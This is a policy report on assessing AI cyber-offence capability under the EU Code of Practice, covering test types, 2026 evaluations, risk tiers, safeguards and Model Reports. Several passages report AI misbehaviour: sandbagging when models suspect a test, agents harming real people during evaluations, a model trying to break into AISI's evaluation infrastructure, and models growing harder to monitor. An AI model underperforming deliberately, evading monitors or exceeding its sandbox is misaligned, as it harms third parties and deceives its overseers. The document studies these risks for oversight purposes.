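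A model's harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results, and changing it can reverse a finding. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reports that Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. An inexpensive harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If the provider of one of those other models had stopped after the first round, it could have reported in good faith that its model was unable to complete the attack.

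Giving a model an attacker's tools can also be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face also began in a cyber evaluation. A provider may therefore have good reason to withhold some of an attacker's tools, but it should then assume that the model's true capability is higher than its score.

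### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| **Question sets:** the model answers questions about hacking | Whether it has the basic knowledge | Whether it can act on that knowledge |
| **Capture-the-flag exercises:** it breaks into a small, deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text | Individual skills, cheaply and with many repeats | Whether it can combine those skills in a long attack |
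| **Simulated networks ("cyber ranges"):** it works its way through many machines to a target | Planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes | Performance against alert defenders, unless the range includes them |
| **Flaws in real software:** it attacks current products | Ability against the systems people actually use | Whether a flaw would lead to a large attack |
| **Uplift studies:** people attempt tasks with and without the model | How much the model helps those people | Small effects, or help to attackers unlike the participants |

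The right test depends on which step of the scenario is the bottleneck. For the worms that Halstead and Righetti studied, the bottleneck was a rare kind of exploit, so tests on real software would be the most relevant. For the attacks on manufacturers, the provider would also need a simulated network, because the attackers have to move through the victim's systems after getting in.

A model's failure is particularly hard to interpret when the test uses real software. The designers of a capture-the-flag exercise know that a solution exists. Nobody knows this about a current web browser, so a model that finds no vulnerability may be weak, or the browser may have none that a capable model could find.

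Uplift studies come closest to the Code's definition, which is about lowering barriers and increasing impact, but they need many participants. In the invented example, the model raised the probability of success from 8% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 3,200 attempts with the model and 3,200 without it. No provider can hire teams of professional hackers on that scale. A study with 30 people can detect only a very large effect, so finding no "significant uplift" would be weak evidence that there was none.

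### Three evaluations from 2026

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

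The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. It would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure, although it typically got halfway. Providers should therefore report partial progress, especially if a human attacker could take over where the model gets stuck.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten runs are too few to establish that the rise from three successes to six on the first network reflects a real improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

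The second evaluation is from the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests complete attacks with many stages, and the "atomic" challenges test narrower skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

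| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed a second exploit. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets.

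Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models. This is a problem for methods like SaferAI's, in which experts judge what would follow if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. It also makes the score of zero on the Elite challenges harder to interpret. Irregular does not give the number of Elite challenges or attempts, and both affect how much evidence that score provides.

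On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy represents a fictional company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, as one would expect under the Code in a test of capability.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network without guidance from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure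 fault stopped the twelfth.

AISI acknowledged that the test differed from an attack on a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Although this was a fault in the test, it illustrates the value of open-ended testing, because the models found a route that the designers had missed.

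Other limitations could make the result too low, since better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is more direct evidence for scenarios in which the model acts alone than for those in which it assists a person.

Cost also matters for those scenarios. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost USD 168. On the scale of operational capacity, hobbyists have up to USD 1,000 for an operation, enough for five such runs. A criminal group with USD 1 million could afford nearly 6,000. Both would first need a way around the safeguards, but after that, money would hardly limit them.

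### Tests that no longer separate models

Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Astra also scored 100% on Irregular's atomic tests of network attacks and of vulnerability research. A stronger model could not score higher on any of these three tests. On evasion, Astra and the model it was compared with had almost the same score, around 50%, so a better model could still score much higher.

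Zero Energy clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors. Its success rates don't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost USD 429, both more than two and a half times the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. Recording the time and money each success takes can therefore keep a test useful for a while after models begin to solve it every time.

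A benchmark that every strong model can complete is still useful for identifying weak models, but it can't show that two strong models are equally dangerous. This affects the Code's "similarly safe or safer" route, where a provider compares a new model with an accepted one on light-weight benchmarks. If both score 100%, the new model meets the requirement to score no higher, even though it might be far better at hacking. The Code requires these benchmarks to be at least state-of-the-art, and a benchmark on which strong models already get full marks probably doesn't qualify.

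### How much a failed test proves

Suppose that a model never succeeds in *n* runs of a test. If its true chance of success in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing only failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
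|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |

Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. A small sample is less of a problem when every attempt succeeds. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts at Zero Energy imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78%.

Attackers can usually try more often than testers. A 2% chance of success per attempt gives an attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To limit that overall chance to 10%, the model's success rate would have to be no more than about 0.1% per attempt. Showing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 2,840 runs without a success. At the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would total almost USD 480,000.

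In the invented example, the criminal groups make 2,400 attempts a year with the model's help. Three hundred failed runs would not rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, 24 attacks would succeed each year. If each caused EUR 2.5 million of harm, the total would be EUR 60 million a year.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail the same task 1,000 times for the same reason, in which case more attempts help neither the tester nor the attacker. Repeated attempts on a real network may also alert its defenders. But attackers can move on to easier targets, and runs on one network provide very little evidence about any other. A provider would therefore usually learn more from 30 runs on each of ten varied networks than from 300 on one, although it should then report each network's results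 separately.

The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the test. If the harness is poor or the model refuses, 300 failures put an upper limit on the model's success rate only under those conditions. A provider should therefore improve elicitation before paying for hundreds of runs.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

A model might also fail because it detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise this risk.

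Anthropic found that Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that evaluations provide weaker evidence when models are aware of being tested, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding this awareness.

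The 29% figure does not show that Mythos Preview underperforms on hacking tests, because a model can suspect a test and still perform as well as it can. The finding matters most for tests of behaviour, where a model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in use. In capability tests, it casts more doubt on failures than on successes, because a model can fail on purpose but can't use a skill it doesn't have.

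Successes also need checking because models sometimes cheat. In the evaluation that was impossible to solve, the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an external service. Testers who looked only at the final answer could mistake a successful trick like this for hacking ability, or overlook the hacking ability that the trick required.

Testers can look for sandbagging in several ways. They can train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score may reveal a skill it already had. They can compare its hacking with closely related work, such as finding bugs for a defender. They can also read its reasoning and examine its internal activity, which is one reason Appendix 3.4 mentions access to both. None of these methods can prove that a score reflects a model's full ability, and they may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder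 to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that models are losing several properties that help monitors catch them. If the model often suspects a test and its scores are oddly low, the provider should treat those scores as a minimum.

### When outside evaluators are compulsory

Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must test the model for each systemic risk itself and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it. There are two exceptions for cyber offence.

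The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk. A model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different attack scenario, its benchmark scores are no higher than the accepted model's apart from negligible or harmless differences, and nothing else known about it suggests a material increase in risk. The exception applies to one risk at a time, so a model could be exempt for cyber offence and still need outside testing for biological weapons.

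The second covers a provider that looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must begin the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint any, it may continue without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support, but the Code does not exempt them.

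Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, by the same standards that apply to its own team. It may not undermine the evaluation by storing or analysing their test inputs and outputs without permission. A provider that could see the tasks might train the model to pass them, or to refuse those particular requests.

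Independence is harder to judge. The Code rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but someone has to pay for the tests, and that may be the provider. A company that earns 5% of its income from one AI developer is less dependent on it than one that earns 80%, but the Code sets no limit.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The AI Office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Participants were generally positive but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, but a provider can use it to see what the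 AI Office is likely to ask about its choice of evaluator.

The workshop dealt with evaluators that providers engage themselves. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) made clear in June that the workshop would not cover the experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act.

A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get prolonged access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for it asks what access the evaluators should have, who should grade them, and when a provider may delay or redact their findings.

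For cyber offence, the main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they could see how the provider obtained its results. They could check whether it tried a better harness, how many runs it discarded, and whether a stronger version of the model already exists inside the company. An evaluator who gets a finished model for 20 days would struggle to find out any of this. But people who spend months working alongside a provider's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. The Commission's call mentions rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

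## Setting risk tiers and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A test score alone cannot settle whether a provider may release a model, because the provider must also decide how much capability is too much. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is strong evidence of capability but does not establish whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider sets the criteria for that decision, must describe and justify them in its Framework, and must then apply them to each model.

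### What Measure 4.1 requires

The criteria are normally risk tiers, which are levels of capability that correspond to levels of risk. For some systemic risks, a provider may use another kind of criterion, such as the verdict of an expert panel, if tiers are unsuitable. Measure 4.1(1)(b) does not allow this for the four specified risks, which include cyber offence, so a provider must have tiers for cyber offence.

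The provider must define its tiers in terms of model capabilities. It may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other measures, but a tier could not consist only of "expected harm above EUR 500 million a year". This rule seems sensible because a provider can test a capability, whereas an estimate of harm also depends on guesses about criminals. Capability tiers also stay fixed when competitors release stronger models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline shifts with such releases, total risk could rise unnoticed.

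The tiers must also be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. Without an unreached tier, the Framework would not set out when a more capable successor needs stronger safeguards. A provider whose new model reaches the highest tier therefore has to add a higher one.

Under Measure 4.1(2) and (3), the provider must describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify how using them "ensures" that it is. Listing capability levels is not enough, because the provider also needs to connect each level to harm and explain why that much harm is tolerable. For example, it could use a risk model to show that, below a certain tier, added harm stays under EUR 500 million a year, and then give reasons for tolerating harm up to that amount.

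The argument has to cover both cyber offence and the overall systemic risk from the model. A model that is just within each limit, one for cyber-attacks and one for biological weapons, may still be too dangerous overall. The same applies within cyber offence. The invented attacks on manufacturers are only one scenario, and if their risk alone reaches the provider's limit, any risk from other scenarios will take the total over it.

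### A weak tier and a sound one

Here is a weak tier for cyber offence:

> Tier 3: The model gives significant help with serious cyber-attacks.

And here is a sounder one, with invented figures:

> Tier 3: The model takes administrative control of simulated company networks in at least 20% of runs, without human help and against automated defences. Its safeguards are off, and it has had as much elicitation as ten professional criminals could manage. The test uses ten networks the model has not seen before, with 30 runs on each and up to EUR 1,000 of computing per run.

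Two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the weak tier. A provider could also wait for the results before deciding what "significant" means. With the sounder tier, the provider commits in advance to a task, a success rate and a budget, and an outside evaluator could repeat the test.

A tier must be linked to harm as well as measurable. "Scores 80% on a public hacking benchmark" is measurable but has no obvious connection to harm, and a benchmark on which strong models already score 100% leaves little room for a higher tier. The figure of 20% therefore needs a justification from the risk model. Suppose the provider's experts judge that a model at this level would raise the criminal groups' chance of success to 11% per attempt. With 2,400 attempts a year and EUR 2.5 million of harm per success, total harm would be EUR 660 million a year.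 Subtracting the EUR 160 million that would occur without the model leaves EUR 500 million, which is the provider's limit. The experts may be wrong, but the AI Office can see that the 11% estimate is the judgement to question.

A provider that wants a published starting point could use the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. It has two cyber tiers. A model reaches the first when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the second when it can do the same with 40-hour challenges. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, which puts it past the first tier on that one task but doesn't show whether it reached the second. METR's August 2025 draft had only the eight-hour tier, so a provider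 that had adopted it would probably have needed another tier by spring 2026.

The template is meant to be adapted. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code, and that a provider may need separate tiers for helping novices and experts. A 50% success rate is also a late warning for attacks that criminals can repeat cheaply, because a far lower rate is enough for them.

### The safety margin

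The provider must apply its tiers with a safety margin, which in practice means treating a model as having reached a tier somewhat before the test results show that it has. The Code does not set the size of this margin, but the margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty.

The sources of the risk may change after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable. Booz Allen's tests showed that a better harness can make a model more capable without retraining.

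The assessment itself may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or did too few runs. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If a provider's last two models turned out to be better at hacking than its tests had suggested, the provider should expect the same of the third.

The safeguards may also fail. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time in OpenAI's jailbreak trials. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

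The first two uncertainties affect whether the model has reached a tier. Suppose Tier 3 begins at a 20% success rate and the model succeeds in 36 of 300 runs, or 12%. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on its true success rate, at 95% confidence, is just over 15%. The provider then raises this limit by a third to allow for imperfect elicitation and better tools after release, which brings it to just over 20% and puts the model in Tier 3. The size of that increase is a judgement, which the provider could defend by showing how much new harnesses had improved the scores of its earlier models.

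Safeguards need a separate allowance, because the provider runs this test with them off. Suppose the model would add EUR 2 billion of harm a year without safeguards, and the limit is still EUR 500 million. The safeguards must then prevent at least 75% of the harm. If the provider estimates that they prevent 80%, the remaining EUR 400 million is within the limit, but if the true figure is 70%, the remaining harm is EUR 600 million, which exceeds it. An estimate of 90% is much safer, because the remaining harm would reach the limit only if it were two and a half times the expected EUR 200 million.

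### Proceed, restrict, withhold or withdraw

Measure 4.2 allows a provider to go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first choose measures that make them acceptable.

| Decision | When it fits | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The risk is acceptable with the safety margin included | The model is well below the lowest worrying tier |
| Restrict | The risk is acceptable only for some users or uses | Only vetted security teams get access |
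| Withhold | No available safeguard makes the risk acceptable | The model stays off the market while the provider improves its monitoring |
| Withdraw or recall | The risk becomes unacceptable after release | A new harness takes a released model past a tier |

A provider must act once it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. It must add safeguards or security measures, then repeat the assessment to check whether the risk is now acceptable.

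Measure 4.2 also applies to developing and using a model, so keeping a dangerous model inside the company may not be enough. An employee could misuse it, or an intruder could steal it. In an extreme case, the provider would have to stop training.

The provider makes this decision itself and does not need the AI Office's permission. Under Measure 1.1(2)(d), its Framework must describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders influences the decision. A provider could comply by writing that outsiders have no influence, though it would then have to defend that answer.

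### Providers set their own limits

The main objection to this system is that the provider writes the standard by which it judges its own model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major regulatory framework specifies what acceptable risk means in measurable terms. In the invented example, the provider itself chose the limit of EUR 500 million. If it had chosen EUR 2 billion, it could have released the more dangerous model without safeguards.

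The choice of unit can matter just as much. OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or USD 1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If OpenAI counted 240 attacks costing EUR 2.5 million each as separate incidents, none would meet the damage threshold.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities and counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and Martino Lena calls it defensible, but OpenAI did not have to identify it as a value judgement. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the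 points at which providers make such judgements. Providers would have to state and explain their choice at each point, which would make providers easier to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' wide discretion also makes biological evaluations hard to compare.

Three duties in the Code limit this discretion. First, a provider must justify its criteria. A provider that wants a limit of EUR 2 billion has to explain in writing why Europeans should accept that much extra crime. Its tiers must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. The AI Office could reasonably reject a tier set so high that no foreseeable model would reach it.

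The second is the duty to keep the Framework at the state of the art, so a provider can't defend lax methods by showing that its competitors' methods are equally lax. CSET says that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. That is a fair description of the process the chapter requires, but the chapter does less to settle how much risk a provider may accept. Researchers have no agreed figure for how much harm is tolerable, though they can offer better ways to measure it.

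Third, every signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework, so the Office can notice when one company's limit is far higher than the rest. The public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Each Framework update must come with a changelog explaining what changed and why, which makes it harder to move a tier quietly after a bad test result.

A provider must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The AI Office could therefore have only about a week to read a new Framework before the model is released.

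Together, these duties protect well against careless or evasive reasoning, but less well against a provider that openly argues for tolerating a lot of risk, because the AI Office has no official limit to compare the provider's position with. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may also issue guidance. Either would be a good opportunity to set minimum cyber tiers that apply to everyone.

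### Forecasting the next tier

Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), a provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A forecast of "a 70% chance between March and September 2027, if our computing budget grows as planned" would be usable, but "in the coming years" would be too vague.

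Providers need forecasts because some protections take a long time to build. METR's template requires strong protection against theft before development begins on a model at either cyber tier. For the 40-hour tier, the provider must also tell government cybersecurity agencies about the projected capabilities before development begins, so that they can prepare. A provider that learns only from its final tests that a model has reached the 40-hour tier is too late to meet either requirement.

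Providers may base their estimates partly on joint forecasts. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed how to produce these in March 2026. According to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants considered combining the companies' estimates into an overall industry view, which they could update regularly and use in risk assessments. Research organisations presented possible methods, but the details still needed work.

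Each company knows its own plans but not its rivals', and pooling their estimates could reveal the general pace of progress without exposing anybody's release date. But an average could mislead defenders, who most need to know when the *first* model will reach the next tier. If each of four providers has a 20% chance of reaching that tier within six months, the average is 20%, but the probability that at least one gets there is 59% if the chances are independent. They probably aren't, because the providers use similar methods, so the true figure would be lower, though still likely above 20%. The industry view should therefore include the expected date of the first arrival as well as the average. Each provider also still needs its own estimate, because the duty concerns its own models.

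Outside warnings are a useful check on a provider's own forecasts. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and businesses were months away (Grice, *'Act now': AI models capable of attacks on governments months away*, 2026). Officials called for urgent action (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). A provider that expected such models to take years would have needed to explain why it disagreed. Citing expert surveys might not have been enough, since Halstead and Righetti already consider the forecast from their own worm survey conservative.

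### When acceptance depends on safeguards

A model in a high tier can still be acceptable if safeguards prevent attackers from using its abilities. Under Measure 1.1(2)(b), the provider must describe in its Framework the protections needed at each tier. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust against attempts to defeat them and suited to how the provider releases the model. For cyber offence, the main safeguards are refusals, monitoring, vetted access and staged release.

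Refusals are difficult to get right because hacking skills are often dual-use. Anthropic makes this point about Fable 5, a model it wants defenders to be able to use to scan their code. An attacker might make much the same request about somebody else's code. A model that refuses both requests is of little use to defenders, but distinguishing between the requests requires inferring the user's intent, which attackers can disguise. Attackers can also keep trying. Anthropic therefore invites security researchers to report possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

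Monitoring can catch what refusals miss, because a series of harmless-looking requests may add up to an obvious attack. But some of the damage may be done before the provider closes the account. Limits on how much each account can do also help, and METR's template includes them at the 40-hour tier to prevent long campaigns. They would suit the invented example of attacks on manufacturers, where the volume of attempts caused most of the added harm.

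With vetted access, the provider checks who its customers are before giving them the most dangerous capabilities. METR suggests that a provider could send hacking requests from unvetted customers to a weaker model. At the higher tier, vetting would include measures such as background checks. Vetted customers may get a version that refuses less, so a criminal who steals such an account can get more help from the model than an ordinary customer. The provider should test that version separately. GovAI found that biological evaluations had largely focused on standard releases and had covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. Cyber evaluations could easily have the same gap.

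In a staged release, the provider starts with a few users and admits more as it learns how they use the model. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A staged release can reduce risk only if the provider is willing to stop expanding access when the results are bad.

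Several safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them. If refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and monitoring misses 20%, only 2% get through both, provided the two fail independently. They may not. An attacker with a vetted customer's account might face fewer refusals and attract less suspicion, so a single failure of vetting could weaken both safeguards.

Appendix 3.3 ties the amount of testing to how much the acceptance decision depends on the safeguards. If a model fails even easy hacking tasks, the decision hardly depends on refusals, and a brief check may be enough. If the model can take over a company network and only refusals and monitoring prevent criminals from using it that way, the provider must test both in depth, against people trying to break them. It has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely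 they are to become less effective.

For biological weapons, METR's template requires evidence that thousands of hours of testing cannot find a universal jailbreak (a single method that gets past the safeguards in general), but for the first cyber tier it requires only "best-effort" refusals and filters. The weaker requirement could be adequate if identity checks and monitoring provide most of the protection, in which case the provider should concentrate its testing on those.

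### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to selected, vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, reports that Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse, particularly for cybercrime, and to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. According to Kuśmierz, companies had previously restricted their advanced models mostly for commercial reasons. The article treats the release as an example of the staged and vetted access that the Code describes, and suggests that other providers may soon have to do the same.

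AISI's results for Mythos Preview support the restriction. Kuśmierz also mentions claims that people without formal security training could use Mythos to find flaws and build effective exploits, a lower barrier to entry of the kind the Code addresses. Anthropic could hardly have justified a general release by arguing that the model was weak, so the case for accepting the risk has to rest on the partners and the controls around them.

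Resembling the Code's examples therefore only partly justifies a restricted release. The provider also has to show how it chose the partners, which of their employees can use the model, what it monitors, and what happens if somebody steals an account. Kuśmierz does not discuss these questions, but the answers largely determine how much risk remains.

The case for waiting also weakens with time. Waiting helps defenders only if they use the extra months to find and fix flaws, and only while attackers have nothing comparable. Booz Allen's result weakens the case further, because other models needed only a cheap harness to catch up with Mythos. Where those models were generally available, restricting Mythos kept less from attackers than a simple ranking of the models would suggest. The provider should set a date for reviewing the restriction and state what evidence would justify relaxing it.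 Opening the model to many more people would be a material change in its use, so the provider would need to reassess the risk first.

### Downloadable weights

Most of these safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model's weights (its parameters). The provider can no longer monitor use, check identities or close accounts, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals. The provider can take the files off its website but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has little control over the risk after it publishes the weights.

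To accept the risk of an open-weight model, the provider has to rely mainly on what the model can do without safeguards, after attackers have trained it to be better at hacking. The safety margin should also be wider, because people can use their copies of the model with any harness invented later. In the earlier example, the provider added a third to the success rate to allow for imperfect elicitation and better tools. That might be enough for a model on the provider's own servers, where the provider can tighten access if a new harness appears.

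Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one safeguard that remains after someone downloads the model. It is probably less promising for hacking than for biological weapons. Kuśmierz notes that Mythos's strength in cybersecurity appears to come from a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A provider could not remove that ability without ruining the model as a programming tool.

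METR's template presumes that releasing the weights of a model at the 40-hour tier would be inappropriate. A presumption seems better than a ban, because defenders benefit from open models too. A hospital could use one to scan its own software without sending the code to an outside company. A provider might also be able to show that its model adds little to what people can already download. But the AI Office should be careful with that argument, since each release could be used to justify a slightly stronger one.

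### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals a model has much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open one. A provider that accepts a risk because only vetted customers can use the model therefore also relies on its own security. Under Commitment 6, it must make sure the risks from theft and unauthorised access or release are acceptable.

The provider first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside criminals and insiders, and the goal must account for the model's current and expected capabilities. Appendix 4 lists the protective measures, such as a register of every stored copy of the model's parameters, encryption, and strict limits on who can access the parameters. A provider may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

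The Code lets providers phase in these measures as the model becomes more capable. METR is stricter and ties security to the tiers, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A provider would need protection against most malicious attackers before starting to develop a model at the eight-hour tier, and against sophisticated state-backed attackers for the 40-hour tier. This makes sense for cyber offence, because the people most able to steal a model are also likely to be very good at using it for attacks.

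Commitment 6 stops applying once the provider publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. The Code also exempts a model from this commitment if it is less capable than a downloadable one, but does not explain how to compare the two when one is better at hacking and the other is better at everything else. Since the Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risk, a provider should not claim the exemption if its own model is better at hacking. The exemption covers only the security duties, so the provider must still set tiers for cyber offence and decide whether the risk from the model is acceptable.

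## Filing the Model Report, updating it and reporting incidents

Once a provider has decided that a model's risks are acceptable, it must explain that decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a report for each model, or a joint one if one model's assessment can't be understood without the others. Smaller companies may include less detail, and any provider may refer to documents it has already filed.

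### What the report must contain

Under Measure 7.2, the provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. In the earlier invented example, the risk was acceptable only if safeguards prevented at least 75% of the harm, and one estimate was that they would prevent 90%. The provider would have to report both figures and give good evidence for the 90%, because the decision depends on it.

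The provider must then list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A condition such as "if testing shows that our safeguards prevent less than 75% of the harm" is much more useful than "if the risk increases", because somebody can check it. Each condition that comes true is a reason to update the report, so a provider has some incentive to list few conditions and word them vaguely. The provider must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

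Measure 7.3 requires the provider to include all test results relevant to understanding the risk, so it can't report only the tests on which the model did badly at hacking. For each test, the provider describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where these apply. Without a human baseline, such as AISI's estimate that a human would need 20 hours for its simulated company network, a reader can't tell whether a 30% success rate is alarming.

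The provider must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For cyber offence, this comparison may be the most informative part of the report. Suppose two models would each cause EUR 200 million of added harm with safeguards, but without them one would cause EUR 250 million and the other EUR 2 billion. A new jailbreak would matter far more for the second model.

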